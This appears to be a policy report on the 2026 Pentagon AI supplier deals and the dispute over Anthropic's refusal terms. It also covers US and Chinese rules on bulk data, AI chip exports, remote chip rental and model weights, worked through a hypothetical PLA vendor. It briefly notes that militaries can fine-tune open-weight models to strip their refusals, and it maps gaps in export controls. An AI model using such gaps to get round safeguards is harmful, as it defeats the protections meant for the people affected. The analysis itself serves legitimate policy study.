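On 1 May the Pentagon announced that SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services would supply AI for its classified networks (U.S. Department of War, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). It added Oracle a few hours later. All eight agreed to "lawful operational use", a phrase DefenseScoop (2026) quotes from the press release. Some were still settling the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

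OpenAI has published part of its contract. Google's terms are known mainly from a report in The Information, quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) was still asking the companies for their terms in July.

| Term | OpenAI | Google, as reported | The other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose | Lawful operational use |
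| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased personal data | Domestic mass surveillance "should not" happen without appropriate human oversight | No clause published |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Same wording as for surveillance | No clause published |
| Safety settings | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Google helps to change them at the government's request | No clause published |
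| Stopping a use | OpenAI may end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it | No right to veto lawful operational decisions | No clause published |

OpenAI's clause on purchased data is the most specific of these limits, but it has gaps. Tech Policy Press points out that it forbids only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. An analyst who searched a worldwide location file for foreigners would also process Americans' location trails without deliberately tracking them. The clause does not protect foreigners, and neither did Anthropic's prohibition on surveillance.

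OpenAI also says that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use its models. Read literally, that requirement would apply to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which bought phone location data, but not to Special Operations Command, which bought Locate X. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" the requirement, but it does not appear in the clauses the company published.

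The weapons clause depends on Pentagon policy, which a defence secretary can change. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. But the published text specifies a dated version of only one rule, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the March amendment but said the public should not have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies.

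Google's wording is weaker. Its phrase about human oversight can be read as applying to surveillance as well as weapons, and that reading would permit mass surveillance if enough people supervised it. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google can still turn down individual projects. Tom's Hardware reports that Google left a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms in February, after an internal ethics review.

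### Who should set the limits

The core of the Pentagon's case is that nobody elects the head of an AI company, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget. The case also has a practical side, because a commander can't plan an operation that depends on a company granting an exception by phone. Michael stated that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the appeals court majority warned that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects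 to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

Anthropic does not claim a right to the contract. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could choose not to buy a model that failed to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company bases its case partly on a developer's knowledge of where its model fails and partly on the state of the law. Congress has not settled whether agencies may buy personal data, so accepting "lawful use" as the limit here means accepting the executive branch's own reading of old statutes and the rules it wrote for itself.

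The two sides therefore agree that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but disagree about whether it may also penalise the one that refused. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that the next vendor would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

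The company's supporters seldom agree with each other. The EFF and the libertarian Cato Institute joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) backing the company, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed their own. OpenAI itself told the government that it opposed the designation.

The need for reliable weapons and software is a good reason to stop using Claude, including in contractors' work on military systems. It is a much weaker reason for Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic, the part that Lin blocked and the appeals court did not restore.

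### What refusal changes

Anthropic had more leverage than any company that refuses later is likely to have. Claude was at first the only AI model available on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald, and it was already part of Maven. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove it. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and a rival's model presumably needs similar checks.

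Even so, the Pentagon had eight other suppliers within nine weeks. Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". If one of the eight now objected to a use, the others could probably take over much faster than anyone could replace Claude.

Suppliers have even less control over how militaries use open-weight models. Nvidia's agreement centres on its open Nemotron models, according to TechSpot. Once the Pentagon has a model's weights on its own machines, the developer can't withdraw the model or see what it does, and military engineers can fine-tune it to remove its refusals. A licence could still forbid a use, but Meta's terms did not stop PLA researchers from adapting Llama.

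A supplier keeps some influence as long as its model can do things that others can't. Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model despite the ban, because of its cyber warfare abilities. Several companies' models could handle work such as summarising reports or searching location trails.

Anthropic's refusal also affected what other companies signed. OpenAI's clause on purchased data came three days after Anthropic's exclusion, amid criticism prompted by the dispute. The clause was probably the most useful result of the refusal, although Google's reported terms two months later contain nothing as specific. Employee protests achieved less than they had in 2018. According to Fortune (2026), Turner wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal.

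Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if the courts let them take effect. Few smaller companies could risk that. One company's refusal also does little for people whose phone data an agency has already bought, because the agency still has the data and can search it with another supplier's model or a downloaded one.

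## Controls on data, chips and models crossing borders

The US government interprets the law as allowing an American data broker to sell the Defense Intelligence Agency a year of location records from 100,000 American phones. Federal rules that limit data transfers to certain countries prohibit the broker from selling the same records to a Chinese company. The United States also restricts exports of the chips that train and run AI models, and in 2025 it came close to restricting exports of the models.

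### The American rule on bulk data

The Justice Department's bulk-data rule, 28 CFR Part 202, names six "countries of concern": China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It restricts deals that would give sensitive data about Americans to those governments or to "covered persons", such as companies based in those countries and foreign companies that they at least half own.

The legal summary *New DOJ Restrictions on Cross Border Data Transactions Take Effect April 8* lists six categories of sensitive data covered by the Justice Department's rule on cross-border data transactions. The rule applies only above a minimum amount for each category. Its full text is in the Federal Register as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025).

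| Category | The rule applies to data on more than |
|---|---|
| Human genetic data | 100 people |
| Related biological data, such as protein profiles | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as an advertising ID with an internet address | 100,000 people |

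The count covers all deals between the same two parties over 12 months, so a broker can't avoid the rule by splitting a file into small sales. A file on 100,000 phones is 100 times the limit for location data.

Privacy World's *Countdown to October 6th* (2025) explains that the rule counts data even if the seller has anonymised or encrypted it, whereas state privacy laws generally exempt data that no longer identifies anyone. The stricter approach makes sense for location trails, since a few known places and times can identify a phone's owner.

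There is no minimum for "government-related data". This includes locations recorded at listed government sites and sensitive data that a seller markets as being about government staff, including soldiers.

The rule bans data brokerage with countries of concern and covered persons. Brokerage means selling data, licensing access to it, or making a similar commercial deal with a recipient who did not collect it directly from the people it describes. The rule also bans most deals that would give these buyers bulk genetic data. It restricts, but does not ban, contracts with suppliers, employees and investors. For example, an American hospital chain could hire a Chinese cloud company to store 50,000 patients' health records, but only under federal security requirements designed to keep the company from reading the records.

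Data can also reach China through a buyer in another country. According to Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Restricting Flow of Bulk Sensitive Personal Data* (2025), brokerage with any other foreign buyer is also banned unless the seller meets certain conditions. The main one is a contract in which the buyer promises not to pass the data to a country of concern. In an example from the federal regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, an American company that supplies data to an advertising exchange must obtain this promise. The promise is hard to check because an exchange may send each phone's details to many bidders, and the American company can't see what they do with them.

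### How the rule treats a trained model

The ban on data brokerage can apply to licensing an AI model. In the first example in CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions*, the American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk sensitive data about Americans, and the chatbot can reproduce some of that data. The subsidiary breaks the rule if it licenses the chatbot to covered persons, including its parent company, because it should know that they could extract the data with the right prompts.

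The rule would probably not cover a model if nobody could recover the training records from it. An American company could then train a face recognition network on photos of a million Americans and license it to a Chinese buyer, even though the network's ability to recognize faces came from those photos.

The rule is less clear about weights that a developer publishes for free. Brokerage requires a commercial deal, and a public download may not be one. A developer might therefore be allowed to publish a model that it could not license to a Chinese customer.

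The rule covers personal data, not training data in general. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) raises concerns about specialised data that American firms build for AI developers and also sell to Chinese labs. Much of it consists of purpose-made exercises that describe no real person, so a privacy threshold does not apply to it. Dagher argues that the government could use existing law to stop these sales.

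### Gaps and enforcement

A Chinese company that collects Americans' locations through its own app needs no broker, so the ban on brokerage does not cover the collection itself. The rule also exempts publicly available data, which includes much of what scrapers copy.

The Justice Department's data rule works in one direction only. According to Paul Weiss, the department did not intend to stop Americans from obtaining data from covered persons. An American broker may therefore buy Chinese people's location records from a Chinese company, if Chinese law lets the company sell them.

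The Justice Department's Sensitive Data Rule took effect on 8 April 2025. The department allowed a grace period until early July and expected full compliance by 6 October, according to Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for "bulk data"* (2025). In its compliance guide, the department (2025) tells American companies to know what kinds of data they hold and how much, and warns that the ban on evading the rule applies to foreigners. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

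The public record of enforcement consists mostly of guidance and deadlines, which show what the department expects of companies but not how many deals it has stopped. The threat of prison may deter large American firms with legal departments, but it is less likely to deter a small broker that doesn't ask who owns its customer.

### The 2024 law on data brokers

Congress had already passed the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act in April 2024. It bars data brokers from selling or otherwise providing Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. A company can count as controlled if people or firms from one of the four countries own 20% of it, while the Justice Department's rule sets the threshold at 50%.

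The law has no minimum volume, so selling one person's location trail can break it. Its list of sensitive data is also longer and includes private messages, browsing over time and membership in the armed forces. A broker that sold a list of 500 soldiers to a Chinese company would break the law even if the list contained no locations.

But the law applies only to brokers that sell data they did not collect directly from the people it describes. It would not cover a weather app's developer that sold its own users' locations, though the Justice Department's rule could still apply. The law protects people who live in the United States, so it is unclear whether it covers a soldier stationed in Germany. It also does not require buyers in friendly countries to promise not to resell the data.

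In January 2025 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, and an Irish partner asked the FTC, which enforces the law, to investigate Google, alleging that its advertising auctions passed Americans' data to companies in China. The law is hardest to apply to such auctions because they give data to the losing bidders without selling it to them in the usual sense.

Neither American measure covers most foreign brokers. A company like Predicio, the French firm linked to Venntel's data supply, could collect locations from phones near an American base in the Middle East and sell them to another government without involving an American seller. US Central Command has reported adversaries using commercial location data against its troops.

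### China's limits on outbound data

China's rules on sending personal information abroad apply to every destination. Under rules from March 2024, a company must pass a government security assessment before it sends abroad ordinary personal information on more than a million people in one year, or sensitive information on more than 10,000. For smaller amounts of sensitive information, it must usually sign a standard contract with the recipient and file it with the regulator, or obtain a certificate. Transfers of ordinary information on fewer than 100,000 people are generally exempt from these procedures, as are many transfers that a customer needs, such as those for booking a foreign hotel.

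Operators of critical infrastructure must pass the assessment however much data they export. The same applies to any company exporting "important data", which covers information whose leak could harm national security. The Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

An American broker cannot legally sell location trails from 5,000 phones to a Chinese company, but can sell them to a German one that promises not to pass them to a country of concern. A Chinese company could send the same number of trails to the United States or Germany after signing the standard contract and getting each user's separate consent.

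Beijing has enforced its data laws against large companies. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, regulators opened a security review. A year later they fined it 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), citing illegal collection of customers' data and risks to national security. They did not publish details of those risks. The case is good evidence that China punishes companies over customer data, but weaker evidence that Didi had sent any abroad.

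### Licences and lists

The United States controls chip exports through licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), part of the Commerce Department, decides whether a company may ship a controlled product to a particular customer. The rules still apply after the product leaves the United States, so a dealer in Singapore may also need an American licence to resell it.

For AI chips, the bureau measures "total processing performance" (TPP). In simplified form:

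TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H200 chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives it a score of about 15,800. Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security normally refused licences to export chips this powerful to China. It then began considering applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have limited memory speed, including the H200, according to the text of the rule.

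The new policy covers shipments from the United States to China. The bureau still normally refuses licences for Chinese-headquartered companies' sites in other countries (Federal Register, 2026). Under these rules, a Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of receiving H200s in Shanghai than at its data centre in Malaysia.

The US Entity List names foreign organisations that the government considers a threat, and exporters need a licence to send them anything covered by American export law, including software. Mayer Brown (2026) describes a German engineering company that the Justice Department investigated over exports of products and software to a listed Chinese company. The department declined to prosecute under its policy on companies that report themselves and cooperate. Mondaq's *Enforcement Insights Q2 2026* (2026) identifies the company as Bosch and reports that it agreed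 to give up $11.4 million in profits, part of which counts towards a $36.2 million penalty from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The case shows that ignoring the list can be expensive even for a supplier that is not American.

Putting a company on the Entity List doesn't necessarily stop the PLA from buying its technology. The speech recognition company iFlytek has been on the list since October 2019, but its former subsidiary iFlytek Digital won 20 AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024.

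The military end-use rule covers buyers that are not on any list. An exporter needs a licence to send certain products to China if it knows that they are for the PLA or for making weapons. The exporter is responsible for asking how the products will be used, so the rule works best when the customer is obviously military. A small software company with civilian clients can buy a server for its office and later use it on a PLA contract without the seller finding out.

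Unlike an export control, the Pentagon's 1260H list mainly stops the Pentagon from contracting with the listed companies and, from June 2027, from buying their products through other suppliers. American firms may still sell to those companies and invest in them, unless another rule forbids it. Alibaba is suing over its listing, which suggests that the label harms a company's reputation, but the label doesn't prevent anyone from supplying the PLA.

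### Renting chips abroad

For years a Chinese company could legally rent chips it was not allowed to buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The chips could stay in Malaysia, for example, while only data and results crossed the border.

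Some Chinese AI companies may also have obtained the advanced Nvidia chips themselves, through subsidiaries in places like Malaysia and without the necessary licences, a possibility examined in a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). The bureau responded on 31 May with guidance that sales to such subsidiaries had required a licence since 2023. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August the bureau was also mapping how Chinese firms legally rented chips overseas. The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model close in ability to the best American ones, had drawn attention to the practice.

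The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a company to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the company knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule depends on where the data centre's customer has its headquarters, not on where the chips are. It is therefore broader than Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) suggests, which describes it as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

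The rule also applies to chips already abroad if a data centre later starts serving such customers. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, except for American-headquartered companies that report their shipments.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, at one data centre or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit makes sense for a government worried about the largest models, because 760 chips would take about 14 years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the 2025 controls on models would have applied. This assumes each chip achieves 300 trillion useful operations per second, about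 a third of its maximum.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show each customer, because the bureau reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese shopping or video platform may therefore keep processing data about its customers' behaviour on advanced chips abroad. The rule limits computing power by purpose and does not restrict the data itself.

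### Evidence of smuggling and of effect

In *Three Charged with Conspiring* (2026), the Justice Department announced the indictment of three people for allegedly diverting to China servers that were assembled in the United States and contained advanced American AI technology. Ferreira (2026), in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, reported on a wider trade in restricted chips. An indictment is only an allegation, but together these accounts suggest regular trade rather than isolated thefts.

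The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips.

Nanos and colleagues base part of their case on a gap in trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as many Taiwanese servers, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so only China's figures count a Taiwanese server that arrives through Malaysia as trade between the two. The category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell to China. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each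 on average, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much.

The price is good evidence that many of these servers contain AI chips. It does not show who used them or which shipments broke the law, because some could have had licences. No published figure separates the PLA's chips from those of Chinese internet companies.

The November rule had effects within three weeks. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related projects. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. But Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

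### Model weights

A model's weights are much easier to move than chips. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the export of model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have required companies to get a licence before sending the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models to most countries. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose developers keep the weights private. Companies generally had to comply by 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

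That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which industry and several allied governments had opposed. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights, so no American control now applies specifically to weights.

Some general export rules probably still apply. An American company would probably need a licence to send unpublished weights to an organisation on the Entity List, because the list covers software and technology as well as goods. But the Bureau of Industry and Security has long held that letting a foreign customer use software on an American server is not an export if the customer can't download it. Access to a closed model over the internet therefore depends mostly on the developer's own policy, and both OpenAI and Anthropic refuse customers in China.

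American export controls do not cover technology that anyone can already obtain, so they do not apply to published weights. The 2025 rule kept this principle and also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since a foreign buyer could download the better one. A licence requirement would achieve little once thousands of people have a copy. Congress could require approval before a company publishes weights, but that would restrict publication inside the United States and burden researchers and small companies that depend on open models.

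China controls the export of some models trained on consumer behaviour. In August 2020 it added technology for personalised recommendations to the list of technologies that need an export licence. This gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok, whose recommendations depend on what millions of users watch. The American chip rule also treats recommender systems as a special case, but it exempts their use of chips.

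### One vendor's model, step by step

A hypothetical software company in Shenzhen with 30 employees copies 40 million public posts by people in Taiwan and the United States, rents chips in Malaysia, and fine-tunes an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on the posts. It sells the result to a PLA unit that wants to predict how a message will spread. In reality, GoLaxy has scraped posts about foreigners, PLA researchers have fine-tuned Llama, and PLA units have requested this kind of software.

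Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token, a word or piece of a word. If the posts average 25 tokens, they contain a billion tokens in all, so one pass through them takes:

6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

Eight H200s, each doing 300 trillion useful operations per second, would finish in about two days. Renting them would cost about $1,600 at an assumed $4 per chip per hour, while the average PLA contract won by a nontraditional vendor was worth about $170,000. Eight chips amount to about 1% of the November rule's threshold.

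| Step | Rules that could apply | Would they stop the vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the posts | Platforms' terms; Chinese privacy law; the GDPR for people in the EU | Probably not |
| Add location data bought from an American broker | Bulk-data rule; 2024 law on brokers | Yes, if the broker checks who the buyer is |
| Download the model | The developer's licence | No |
| Send the posts to Malaysia | China's outbound-data rules | Probably not for posts collected abroad |
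| Rent eight chips | November 2026 rule; guidance on military intelligence | Probably not |
| Fine-tune the model | None | No |
| Sell it to the PLA | No foreign licence needed | No, though the US could list the vendor later |

The bulk-data rule doesn't cover the scraping, because no American company sells anything and the posts are already public. The rule would matter only if the vendor wanted nonpublic data, such as phone locations to match with the posts. The GDPR would apply if the vendor monitored people in Europe, but European regulators have little power over a company with no office or assets there.

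China's rules would have applied if the vendor had copied posts from Weibo instead. Sending posts by more than a million Chinese users to a Malaysian server would have required a security assessment, which might have made it simpler for the vendor to use chips in China. Information that a company collects abroad, brings into China and sends out again is largely exempt, so the rules do more to keep Chinese users' data in China than to protect the Taiwanese and American users in this case.

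The vendor is most likely to have trouble when renting chips. Summaries of the November rule differ on whether the threshold counts all of a data centre's Chinese customers together or each one separately. If it counts them together, a data centre that already serves a large Chinese AI lab could need a licence, and its operator might turn away all Chinese customers to avoid the paperwork. The vendor could go to a smaller data centre or use a server in China. In May 2025 the bureau also warned that suppliers may need a licence if they know that a customer is using their chips to train a model for military intelligence, but the vendor has no reason to tell its supplier.

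No export or data control applies to the fine-tuning that creates the military product, because the company is running ordinary software on data and weights it already has. Foreign law cannot reach the sale either, since a Chinese company is supplying a Chinese buyer. If the US government later discovered the contract, it could put the vendor on the Entity List, but that would cut off American products the vendor had barely used.

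### Arguments over the controls

Supporters of chip controls would say that this example leaves out the training of the 70-billion-weight model, which takes far more computing power than fine-tuning. They would argue that if Chinese labs can't get enough chips, their next open-weight models will be weaker, and so will everything that small vendors make from them. The bureau's reasoning for the November rule supports this argument, because it focuses on advanced models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

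The argument is sound for the most capable models, but American companies weaken it by publishing the weights of their own models. Meta and Nvidia have done so with Llama and Nemotron, so a vendor in Shenzhen could still build on an American model if Chinese models fell behind. Chip controls would reduce what the PLA could get from small vendors only if the best open-weight models also became less available.

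Listing individual companies can be too slow. Most of the PLA's AI suppliers that CSET identified are not under US sanctions. The US government could list them, and that could seriously harm a drone maker that needs American components. But many of the suppliers are young, and a software company with few assets can close and reopen under another name faster than officials can collect the evidence to list it.

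Critics also warn that controls speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. A company that can't rely on Nvidia has a strong reason to buy from Huawei, and its orders help Huawei improve. Chinese engineers would then write their software for Chinese chips, and the United States would lose sales and influence. Nvidia has made this argument for years and has an obvious commercial interest in it.

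It is hard to measure how much of this substitution the controls have caused, because China was already trying to make its own advanced chips before 2022. Chinese chips are probably not yet good and plentiful enough to replace Nvidia's, since buyers would otherwise have little reason to pay middlemen for the hundreds of thousands estimated to be smuggled. The controls may therefore be slowing Chinese AI now while encouraging competitors that will make the controls less effective later. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly Huawei and others catch up, and on how much a delay of a year or two is worth.

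The chip controls make little difference to the people whose data is involved. Searching a file of phone locations or scraped posts takes far less computing power than training a large model, and neither the Entity List nor the November rule depends on where a dataset came from. The data rules are more relevant, and are probably most useful against sales by American brokers, who are subject to American law and have to decide whether to sell to each buyer.

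None of these measures limits the military of the country that adopted it, because they all concern foreign buyers. The bulk-data rule exempts the official business of the US government, so the Pentagon may buy data that a Chinese company may not. China's outbound rules do not apply when a company in Shenzhen gives customers' records to the PLA, because the records never leave the country. A state law such as Maryland's ban on selling precise location data would keep that data from both militaries, because it applies to all buyers.
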